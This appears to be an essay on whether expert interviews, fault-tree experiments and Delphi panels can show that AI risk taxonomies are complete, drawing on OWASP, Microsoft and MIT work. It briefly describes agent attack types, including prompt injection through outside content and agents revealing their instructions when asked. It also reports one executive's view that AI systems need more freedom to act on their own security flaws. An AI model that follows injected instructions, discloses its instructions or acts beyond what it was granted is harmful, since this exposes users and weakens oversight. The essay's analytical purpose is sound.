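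The tool also labelled each threat using STRIDE, an established taxonomy of six threat types such as spoofing and tampering. The experts could correct these labels, but seven of the eight changed none. Crossman and colleagues conclude that the experts saw no need for changes. However, those seven experts rejected at least 50 threats as false between them, and it seems unlikely that they all checked the labels of threats they considered impossible. Asking the experts to label the threats from scratch would have been a better test, because it is easy to leave a label that somebody else has filled in.

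The experts had written their own analyses before they saw the tool's list of threats, but in such different ways that Crossman and colleagues could not use them as a standard. The study therefore counted threats that the tool wrongly included, but not those it missed.

### Interviews that help build a taxonomy

Microsoft used interviews to refine a taxonomy of failures in AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as produce text. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company's red team first catalogued failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents. Colleagues from across the company then vetted the taxonomy, and the team interviewed outside practitioners to "polish the taxonomy further".

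Microsoft's whitepaper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, gives the interviews a different role, as the first of two stages for understanding what agents are like now and what they may become. The interviews may have served both purposes, but the difference affects what they prove, because if interviewees help to decide the categories, their later approval is partly approval of their own suggestions. The announcement omits how many people the team interviewed, what it asked them and whether anyone objected, so readers can't judge how demanding the interviews were.

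A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories. Twelve months of attacks on deployed agents had confirmed some of the original predictions, falsified others and exposed failures the team had not anticipated. One new category covers attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, for example with text too small for a person to read. Another covers agents that reveal their tools, instructions or approval rules, which attackers can exploit.

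The interviewees could not have foreseen all of these additions. One concerns weaknesses in protocols for connecting agents to tools, and the industry had only begun to standardise these protocols when the first version came out. Another, "goal hijacking", is mostly a finer distinction within an existing category. But revealing internal details is a simpler failure, and a practitioner in early 2025 could plausibly have known about it. Microsoft's red team often obtained these details just by asking the agent, and this helped in many of its most damaging attacks. The original taxonomy had no separate category for this failure, even after internal vetting and outside interviews.

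### Choosing ten entries by vote

OWASP assembled nearly 500 experts for its first list of language model vulnerabilities, and more than 125 of them contributed actively. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats, and cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. The 2025 edition again combined brainstorming, voting and feedback from professionals, according to OWASP (2024).

Only the brainstorming in this process bears on completeness, because contributors could propose whatever they had encountered. The votes then ranked the proposals, which suits a Top 10 because it has to leave things out. An entry's place on the list shows that many practitioners considered it important, but a threat may be absent because it ranked below tenth or because nobody proposed it.

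For the August 2026 edition, OWASP compared the vote with recorded events for the first time. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a security company, that the team had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The vote made up three-quarters of each entry's final score and the incidents one-quarter.

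These weights greatly limit how much the incident data can change the ranking from the vote. On a hypothetical scale of 0 to 100, an entry that scored 100 in the vote and 0 on incidents would get 75 overall, while one that scored 20 in the vote and 95 on incidents would get only 39. The project's leaders defended the weighting by arguing that one noisy year of data should not override practitioners' collective judgment.

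The two sources agreed about some risks and differed sharply about others:

| Entry | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Close to the incident record | Close to the vote | 2 |
| Excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) | Close to the incident record | Close to the vote | 3 |
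| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents: teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk because it is famous. Microsoft's year of attacks on agents supports the voters' ranking, since injecting instructions through outside content was the most reliable way to gain a first foothold.

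Misinformation is a more worrying case. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a wrong answer can now lead an agent to take a wrong action, and OWASP's record suggests this happens more often than voters assumed. The voters' jobs may explain some of the gap. Wilson told ReversingLabs he was surprised that practitioners surveyed for OWASP's second list wanted advice on safety and bias, which had not previously been part of a security team's work. Even a large panel of security specialists may therefore underrate a harm that needs no attacker.

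### Why approval is easy to get

Interviewees may approve of a taxonomy for reasons unrelated to its quality. One is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Both general statements in the JPMorgan study were favourable to the tool, so an expert who agreed with everything would have given it top marks. Acquiescence may also have affected answers to the specific questions, where experts agreed that 16 threats were realistic and then called the same 16 false positives. This is suggestive at most, because some may have meant that a threat was realistic in general but impossible on that system. Researchers can measure acquiescence better by giving half the respondents the opposite statement, such as "the categories leave out important risks".

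Courtesy adds to the problem when the people who wrote a taxonomy ask the questions themselves. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents a national cybersecurity agency's feedback on its list of risks from agents. The agency gives thanks for the chance to review "another phenomenal document" and calls it very clear and well structured. The praise may well be sincere, but a thank-you letter is unlikely to contain much criticism, and the people who received this one chose which passage to publish.

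OWASP (2026) announced its new list of language model risks with five comments from sponsors and supporters, all of them positive. These comments appeared in a press release and are not survey evidence. When ReversingLabs collected views on the same list, Larry Maccherone, a software executive, questioned the high rank of excessive agency, arguing that AI systems need more freedom to find and repair their own security flaws. He may be wrong, but his objection is more informative than another positive comment would have been.

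The way participants are recruited can determine the result. People who volunteer to discuss a taxonomy probably care about the subject more than most, and may already use the taxonomy or know its authors. SecurityInfoWatch's *OWASP Releases First Top 10 List Targeting Security Risks* (2025) reported that more than 100 researchers and practitioners gave input on the OWASP agent list before an expert board reviewed it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that the board included Peter Bryan and Dan Jones of Microsoft's red team. Bryan had led Microsoft's own taxonomy of agent failures, and Jones had contributed to it. That taxonomy cited an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents.

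Such reviewers are well qualified to correct mistakes, but their approval adds little evidence that the list is complete, because they share much of the background it came from. The consultation on incident trends has a related weakness. Two-thirds of its survey respondents had already discussed the project with the researchers, so the researchers were mostly asking the same people again.

Finally, respondents rarely have anything to compare the taxonomy with. The interviewees in that consultation relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and almost any organised method would seem good by comparison. Crossman and colleagues likewise left a comparison with a rival tool for later. Practitioners who call a taxonomy useful might say the same of many others, or of a plain list of recent incidents.

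### What practitioners can contribute

Interviews are still useful because practitioners have seen failures that outsiders cannot find. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before an event enters a public database: someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and the report must then be picked up and accepted as relevant. An engineer may know of a harm that was never attributed to AI or never recorded. Microsoft's red team could include failures of its own agents in its taxonomy without waiting for journalists to discover them.

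Practitioners are also good at finding unclear wording, as when a reviewer of the MIT Causal Taxonomy objected to calling an AI system an "actor". A single well-explained misunderstanding can justify changing a definition, even without a representative sample, because other readers could easily make the same mistake.

Practitioners can also say whether a scheme fits their work, which is hard to judge from outside. Despite the enthusiasm for classifying incident trends, some interviewees were unlikely to find the methods directly useful. People who test models before release set their priorities by the models' capabilities and deployment dates. For others, existing rules already determined what to check. Consultants thought the trends could help justify spending on governance, but the data might arrive too slowly for them. A reader can learn who the scheme is for much more precisely from these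 answers than from the 95% who would use trustworthy results.

### Letting the taxonomy fail

An interview study is a real test only if some answers would count against the taxonomy. Several choices make such answers more likely:

- Recruit people who use a different taxonomy or none, and report how many declined to take part.
- Have someone other than the authors conduct the interviews, and keep the answers anonymous.
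- Ask for failures the interviewee has seen before showing any categories.
- Supply cases that the authors did not select, and leave the labels blank.
- Show a rival taxonomy as well, with the names removed from both.
- Decide beforehand what result would lead the authors to withdraw or narrow their claim.

Asking for failures first is particularly useful for finding rare risks. Suppose one practitioner in twenty has seen a certain failure and would mention it if asked. The chance that at least one interviewee mentions it is about 34% with eight independently chosen interviewees and 88% with 42. One clear account is enough to show that a category is missing. If the same 42 people voted on whether the category was essential, and only the two who had seen the failure said yes, its content validity ratio would be about −0.9 and researchers would probably delete it.

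A taxonomy's designers also need a rule for how the interview results will change what they claim about it. They could commit to dropping the word "comprehensive" if, say, more than 5% of the failures that interviewees describe have no suitable category. People who did not design the taxonomy should decide which failures fit, because its designers can nearly always stretch a category to cover one more case.

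## Experiments on whether experts notice missing categories

An expert who calls a list of risks complete may not have thought of what is missing. In the 1970s, psychologists tested how well people notice such gaps by removing items from a list of reasons why a car might not start.

### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use such diagrams to estimate how likely a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, is to fail. The tree in the study showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures to start came from each branch.

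Of the college students, 93 saw the full diagram, 29 saw it without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Students with the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". If students whose diagram left out those three branches had allowed for them, they would have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there.

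*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives these figures along with those for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 saw a shortened one.

| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | "Other" if they had forgotten the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
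| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 16.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 9.7% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures, assuming that people forgot the missing branches entirely and divided the failures among the remaining branches in the same proportions as before. The first group of students gave answers very close to these figures, so they hardly allowed for the missing branches.

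The mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same shortened diagram. The difference favors the mechanics, though it is imprecise because there were so few of them. Slovic and colleagues therefore seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. Still, the mechanics left more than half of the missing share out of "other", and the missing branches included the ignition system, which mechanics with the full diagram blamed for a quarter of all failures.

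A second study found the same result, and also found that people given a shortened diagram thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. A short list of AI risks might similarly make a system seem safer overall.

Participants also judged that the same set of problems caused about 30% more failures when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Adding detail within a branch made little difference, so naming a category seems to affect people's estimates more than describing it fully.

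### Three explanations

People might underestimate "all other problems" for several reasons, and Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three:

- **Availability.** Causes that the diagram does not name are less likely to come to mind.
- **Ambiguity.** People think of a cause but count it under a branch that is still there. A loose wire, for example, might go under "battery".
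- **Credibility.** People assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important, so whatever remains must be small.

Russo and Kolzow tested credibility by varying how believable the story accompanying the diagram was. Separately, they isolated availability by observing which causes people could think of, and assessed ambiguity by observing how people sorted causes into branches. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the diagram's designers had not made the causes and branches clear. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, although participants had definite ideas about what a credible diagram should contain.

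This suggests that telling reviewers to be more sceptical is unlikely to help them notice missing categories, because a reviewer can distrust a taxonomy's authors and still fail to think of what they left out. Deference could still affect reviews of AI taxonomies, though, since reviewers may trust a list from a famous university or company more than participants trust a story in a psychology experiment.

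Ambiguity is harder to interpret in a taxonomy review. A reviewer who thinks of price-fixing by AI agents and decides that "competitive dynamics" covers it may be right, or may be stretching the category, as coders sometimes do.

### Why listing a possibility makes it seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the theory in two steps. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If either A or B must be true, the judged probability of A is

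P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Second, a general description usually has no more support than a detailed description of the same thing, and often has less. For example, "homicide" seems less likely than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although the two mean the same thing.

Suppose the causes named on a diagram have a total support of 6, and the remaining causes would have a support of 4 if the diagram named them. People who gave the remaining causes full weight would put 40% under "other". People who gave those causes only half weight would reduce their support to 2, and would put 2/(6 + 2), or 25%, under "other".

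Reversing the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the weight people gave to unlisted causes in the car experiment. The mechanics gave the causes missing from the shortened diagram 0.79 times the share of the other causes when the diagram showed everything, and 0.27 times their share when it did not. The second ratio is about 35% of the first, so the mechanics gave unlisted causes about 35% of their full weight. For the students the weight was about 19% in both groups, even though the missing branches accounted for 39% of failures in one group and 53% in the other. That consistency is some evidence that discounting correctly describes what happened.

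Physicians also discount unlisted possibilities. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses to consider, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. By the calculation used for the mechanics, the unlisted diagnoses kept about 45% of their weight. The mechanics did worse, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

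According to Koehler and colleagues, listing a possibility can affect people's judgments through memory, by reminding them of something they would have overlooked, or through attention, by making them take it more seriously. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians about a man admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one outcome: that he would die in hospital, die later but within a year, live for one to ten years, or live longer. The four average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they came to 164%. Memory is an unlikely explanation, because every physician knows that patients might live for another five years.

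Asking a reviewer directly what is missing may be enough to bring out a risk they know about but have paid little attention to. The question will not help much if they have not thought of the risk at all or never knew of it.

Koehler and colleagues also found that people discount alternatives more when there is strong evidence for the possibility they are judging. Their participants estimated how likely a student was to be majoring in each of four social sciences, given one course the student had taken. Nearly everyone's four estimates added up to more than 100%, and the excess was larger when the course was typical of social science students. If taxonomy reviewers behave the same way, convincing categories could make gaps harder for them to notice, though reviewing a taxonomy is a very different task from guessing a student's major.

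Listing typical examples of a category sometimes has no effect on its judged probability, and listing unusual ones can even lower it. Support theory does not fully explain these results.

### From car faults to AI risks

The experiments suggest that expert reviewers can overlook missing categories even when they are experienced and know to expect gaps, two facts often offered as reassurance about a review. The students overlooked missing categories despite being told in writing that the list might be incomplete and being given a branch for whatever was missing. Fifteen years of repairing cars reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

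Omissions can also affect what people do. In another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache. 20% recommended a brain scan when the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when it named four more conditions. An auditor with a short list of AI risks might likewise order fewer tests.

But the mechanics were estimating frequencies, and nobody asked them to criticise the diagram. A mechanic who put too little under "other" could surely have named the ignition system if asked what was missing. Reviewers of a taxonomy usually are asked what is missing, and they may have days to answer and other taxonomies to consult. So the percentages in the car experiment are not estimates of how often AI experts would overlook a gap.

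Reviewers also have a harder job than mechanics, who see the same faults repeatedly and find out whether their diagnoses were right. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that for experts' intuition to be trustworthy, they must have seen many similar problems and learned the correct answers. Experts are fairly good at finding errors in a design because they recognise the signs of a flaw, but an omission may leave no sign. Strigini suggests that experts who judge a fault tree complete are probably comparing it with complete and incomplete trees they have seen before, and with typical omissions.

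Few people can have had this experience with AI risks. A reviewer may have read twenty taxonomies but could not have checked them against a complete list, because nobody has one. The reviewer can recognise whether a new taxonomy resembles the other twenty, but an endorsement on that basis would mostly show that the taxonomy is familiar. The missing branches in the car experiment were also large and ordinary, whereas a missing AI risk may be rare or may not have happened yet.

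### A test with removed categories

Researchers could settle much of this by running the experiment on a risk taxonomy, with reviewers who criticise the list instead of estimating frequencies. The 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository would be suitable material. The test could go as follows:

1. Recruit experts who have not seen the repository, and ask which other taxonomies they know.
2. Remove three subdomains at random for each reviewer, along with anything that would give them away, such as gaps in the numbering or references in other definitions.
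3. Give a comparison group the full version.
4. Ask everyone whether the taxonomy is complete, and then ask them to name anything that is missing.
5. Have judges who don't know which version a reviewer saw decide whether each suggestion matches a removed subdomain, using rules written beforehand.
6. Divide the number of removed subdomains that reviewers named by the number removed. This is the detection rate.

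Removing subdomains at random matters because researchers who chose them might pick ones whose absence is especially easy or hard to notice. Reviewers must not have seen the full taxonomy, because they could then recall the missing subdomains from memory, which would not test their ability to find a gap.

Removing a subdomain may not leave a real gap if a neighbouring category covers the same risks. To check this, researchers could end the experiment by showing each reviewer a case from a removed subdomain and asking where it belongs. If most reviewers put it in the same remaining category, and independent judges find that category suitable, failing to notice the removal should not count as missing a gap.

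Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 reviewers each see 21 of the 24 subdomains, and each subdomain is removed for five reviewers. The reviewers name 36 of the 120 removals, a detection rate of 30%. Of the 40, 28 (70%) had called the taxonomy complete. In a comparison group of 40 who saw all 24 subdomains, 30 (75%) called it complete. Experts would then have endorsed a list with three known gaps almost as often as the full list, so their endorsement would be very little evidence of completeness.

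An average detection rate can hide large differences between categories. If each of ten reviewers had an independent 30% chance of noticing a given gap, at least one of them would notice it 97% of the time. But suppose the researchers had divided the subdomains in advance into the eight that appear most often in published frameworks and the 16 that appear less often. Suppose also that reviewers noticed 32 of the 40 removals in the common group (80%) and only 4 of the 80 in the other (5%). The overall rate would still be 30%, but the same panel would miss any given gap in the less common group about 60% of the time.

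This comparison would also help show whether experts endorse a taxonomy because it is complete or because it is familiar. If they notice when a common category such as "unfair discrimination" is missing, but not when a rare one such as "AI welfare" is, they are probably checking the taxonomy against others they know. If they notice both equally often, that would suggest they are working out for themselves what could go wrong.

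Researchers could use the same design to test remedies. For example, half the reviewers could list every risk they can think of before seeing the taxonomy. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors break broad categories into specific possibilities before comparing them. If the reviewers who made their own lists first had a clearly higher detection rate, researchers would have good reason to use the procedure in other validation studies.

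Even a high detection rate would not prove a taxonomy complete. The removed categories are all known risks that reviewers may have read about, and the most important gaps are probably harder to find. Researchers could test a more realistic gap by giving reviewers an old edition, such as Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of agent failures, and checking whether they propose any of the seven categories Microsoft added a year later. This would require reviewers who had not since read about those failures, and such people may know less about AI agents in general.

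## Delphi panels

A single reviewer can easily overlook a missing category, but a group might notice it. The Delphi method is a popular way to consult a group. Experts answer the same questions several times without meeting, and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. According to Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, researchers often treat the resulting agreement as evidence. Khodyakov (2023) adds that this agreement often substitutes for empirical evidence when there is none, as is the case for many AI risks.

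### How the method works

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s for military forecasting. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three faults that Dalkey and his colleagues saw in ordinary meetings. The people who talked most had the most influence, although they seldom knew more than the others. Much of the discussion was irrelevant to the problem, and members felt pressure to agree.

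A typical Delphi study avoids meetings as follows:

1. Each panellist fills in a questionnaire privately, often giving reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary, such as the median (the middle answer), the spread and some of the reasons.
3. Each panellist answers again, and may keep or change the earlier answer.
4. The organisers repeat steps 2 and 3, usually for two to four rounds in total.
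5. They report a statistic for the whole group. Many also state whether the panel reached consensus, meaning agreement above a threshold that the researchers have fixed.

RAND's researchers did not require panellists to agree. Dalkey recommended reporting a median partly because it relieved them of the pressure to agree, and he expected that opinions might still differ widely at the end. Even so, Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most cases a wide initial spread of answers narrowed with every round. Researchers can therefore expect some convergence even on questions that the panel gets wrong.

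### Generating categories and rating them

A Delphi panel can help test whether a taxonomy is complete if the panellists name the risks themselves. Some studies begin with an unstructured round in which panellists list the issues they consider most important, as *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014) describes. If the panellists had not yet seen the taxonomy, researchers can then look for risks they named that fit no category, as with interviews.

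The later rounds can undo this benefit if the organisers keep only the risks that most panellists rate as important, because this tends to remove risks that only a few specialists know about. They should therefore publish every distinct suggestion from the open round and use the later ratings only to rank them.

Many panels skip the open round and rate categories that the researchers chose in advance. This saves time and makes the answers easy to compare, but the ratings, like the content validity ratio, cannot show that a category is missing.

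### A panel of 272 AI experts

The largest Delphi study of AI risks to date used fixed categories. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts which of the 24 risk subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository were most severe, who was most vulnerable to them and who should be responsible for addressing them. Saeri and his co-author Slattery had also led the work on the repository.

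The team recruited experts from 37 countries by emailing people in its own database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, opening a public form for self-nomination and approaching people through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The team could track responses only for the emails and colleague nominations, and 163 (20%) of the 826 people invited in these two ways completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more worried about AI than other experts, and that 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

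The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. Before each new round, the team showed panellists charts of the previous ratings, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. It also filled in each person's earlier answers, so panellists only had to edit the ones they wanted to change.

Panellists decided for themselves which risks they knew enough about to rate. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency or interpretability. Based on the published figures, the average panellist claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. This is a generous standard for expertise, although some AI researchers do work on many risks. For each risk, panellists gave two severity estimates, seven ratings of actors' vulnerability, seven of their responsibility and 14 of industries' vulnerability.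 Someone who rated eight risks would have made 240 separate judgments in the first round.

#### Vulnerability and the consensus rule

"Vulnerability" in this study means how exposed a group or industry is to a risk and how badly the risk would harm it, rather than a weakness in a system. Panellists rated it from 1 ("not at all vulnerable") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. However, their supplement gives the second figure as 50%, and their chart captions mention only the 90% condition.

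The panel reached consensus on 81% of the actor-risk pairs with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median rating of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

However, the scale itself could produce much of this difference. Suppose that opinions about two risks are equally spread out. For each risk, 38% of panellists hold the central view, 24% would go one point higher and 24% one point lower, and 7% would go two points higher and 7% two points lower. If the central view is 3, then 38% of ratings are on the median and 86% are within one point of it, which is not consensus under any of the three versions of the rule. If the central view is 5, the top of the scale, panellists who would go higher must also choose 5. Then 69% of ratings are on the median and 93% are within one point of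 it, which is consensus under all three versions.

#### Severity and top concerns

To rate each risk's severity, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no additional measures against AI risks, panellists gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, with the highest, 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities.

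Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus threshold to these estimates and reported the average distributions instead, because a threshold would hide how uncertain people were. This was sensible, as panellists disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. But it means that "18 of 24" counts the domains whose average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10%, and the panel did not reach consensus on that figure. Saeri and colleagues caution that the averages summarise beliefs, and that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move some risks across the 10% line. The study's public website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives less warning, and its headline is that 18 domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

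The panel also had no single dominant concern. Each of the 272 experts could choose up to three top concerns from the full list. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. People can share a list of risks and disagree about which matter most, so the level of agreement on priorities is not evidence for or against the taxonomy.

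### Beliefs about a fixed list

Saeri and colleagues explain in their supplement that they chose the taxonomy because it was the most comprehensive synthesis available and they needed "confidence that the full risk landscape was represented". So they assumed before the first round that the list was complete, and they do not present their study as a test of it.

The published procedure includes no step at which panellists could propose a new category. Someone worried about harm to farm animals, for example, would have had to mention it in a comment or count it under another risk. Inviting panellists to add categories would still have been an imperfect test, because experts who helped to create the list of risks may overlook the same risks it omits. Many of the paper's 188 authors were panellists, and one of the 188 is Gipiškis, who led the catalogue that covered more of the repository's subdomains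 than any other source.

The ratings are also weak evidence of how good the existing categories are. One panellist commented that a lack of transparency was not a meaningful risk in itself, because other categories better captured its consequences. The survey had no numerical rating for this objection, so the panellist gave the risk a low chance of causing harm. Another called multi-agent risks "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. When researchers average such answers with the rest, doubts about whether a category belongs on the list make the risk look milder.

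AI welfare shows the same problem on a larger scale. The severity scale described ten areas of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy. None covered harm to AI systems, so the team told panellists to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Some panellists rated the chance that AI systems would suffer, while others rated the harm to people who wrongly believed that they could. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to interpret its low ratings as a judgment that it was unimportant. They were right to do so, because a survey that is badly suited to a category can give it a low score.

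Two of the highest-rated categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, and "dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own goals. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could belong in both. The average probabilities of catastrophe, 21.0% and 21.5%, may therefore partly cover the same events. The supplement says the taxonomy was designed with mutually exclusive categories, but a footnote in the paper says the repository's team did not treat them that way.

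The most useful evidence about the categories is probably in the written comments, which the team collected for another purpose. One panellist noticed that the severity scale had no level for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team had created this gap by raising the threshold for catastrophe after a pilot. It was unusually easy to find because a missing range stands out in a numeric scale. Another panellist asked for a new actor category for people such as rejected loan applicants, although the survey already had "affected stakeholders". That suggests an unclear definition rather than a missing category. The supplement prints only three to five comments per risk, chosen by the team, so these cannot show how common such objections were. Coders could count them in the complete set.

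### Whether the rounds improve accuracy

Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether Delphi makes estimates more accurate. Dalkey's team at RAND asked university students questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students rarely knew the answer but could make a reasonable guess. After seeing the group's median and the range of the middle half of the answers, they guessed again.

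The new median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. In another comparison, a group answering by questionnaire did better on 13 of 20 questions than a group meeting face to face, and worse on seven. That difference could easily be due to chance. But Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indicators more accurately than groups using whatever methods they liked, and two less accurately.

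Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the studies that had accumulated by the end of the century:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate answers, with no feedback | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

They found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured ways of consulting a group. A count like this also doesn't show how large the improvements were. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that there were few validation studies and that many omitted important details about their methods.

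Rowe and Wright argue that laboratory studies are hard to generalise from because they differ so much from the original method, and that a well-run Delphi might do better. According to the 2014 summary of their review, expert panels tended to benefit more than novice panels. This is encouraging for AI panels, although an AI expert estimating the chance of a catastrophe has far less relevant experience than an economist forecasting next quarter's prices.

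On balance, Delphi rounds probably make numerical estimates somewhat more accurate. This evidence modestly supports using the method for the severity estimates in the 2026 study. It does not support claims that a taxonomy is complete, because none of these results concerns whether a panel can find a missing category.

### Sackman's critique

The best-known attack on the method came from RAND itself. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and argued that their consensus was mostly an illusion. He wrote that panellists who have seen the median have in effect been told the "correct" answer, and that those who still disagree know they may be putting everyone through another tedious round.

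Sackman compared Delphi to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People in a dark room looked at a fixed point of light, which seems to move when there is nothing else to see. They gave very different estimates of the movement when alone, but in groups of two or three their estimates soon converged, even though the light was not moving.

He also worried about snap judgments. When he took part in a Delphi study, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and had no confidence in his answers. Long surveys such as the 2026 study may have the same problem, though Saeri and colleagues do not report how long panellists took.

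Defenders of Delphi replied that precise numerical questions produce objective answers. Sackman responded by citing a 1938 study by McGregor, who asked people to predict the following year's membership of the American Communist Party. When they had no information, the middle half of their answers ranged from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then gave the same people past membership figures that were five times too high, and they agreed closely on an answer that was far too high, with the middle half between 160,000 and 180,000. A different group, which received the correct figures, mostly answered between 33,000 and 38,000.

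McGregor's subjects, however, had reasonably used what looked like a fact rather than given in to social pressure. The study is better evidence that people can agree because they share a source, and AI experts who have all read the same few reports may agree for the same reason. Sherif's experiment is also an imperfect comparison with Delphi panels. His subjects heard one another's answers in person, and none of them could know anything useful about a movement that was not real. Delphi panellists are anonymous and may have knowledge that the others lack.

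Sackman concluded that Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice", and that institutions should stop using it until experiments had established its worth. The later studies reviewed by Rowe and Wright partly counter his criticism, since feedback usually improved accuracy. But Dalkey's own results support Sackman's central complaint. The median pulled students' answers much more strongly than the true answer did, and the answers converged more than the gain in accuracy justified. Conformity did not explain all of the movement, however, because students whose first answers were far from the truth tended to move more than others at the same distance from the median.

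Dalkey found that groups that agreed more closely in the first round tended to make smaller errors. In the second round, after feedback, groups with the same amount of agreement made larger errors than in the first. Agreement among people who have not yet seen one another's answers is therefore better evidence than agreement after feedback.

### Learning, conformity and dropout

Ratings can converge because panellists learn something, because they follow the group, or because dissenters leave. Rowe and Wright recommended studying how panellists change their minds, instead of only comparing Delphi with other methods.

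Some comments from the 2026 study suggest that panellists learned from each other. After reading other people's comments, one panellist raised their rating of the education sector's vulnerability to multi-agent risks from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable, explaining that schools now use many AI tools but vary widely in their IT resources, which makes consistent oversight difficult. Others kept their ratings. One continued to rate regulators as "minimally responsible" for addressing fraud, comparing them to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes they try. Saeri and colleagues do not report how far ratings moved between rounds in either the paper or the supplement, so readers cannot tell which reaction was typical. Others may be able to find out from the team's public data.

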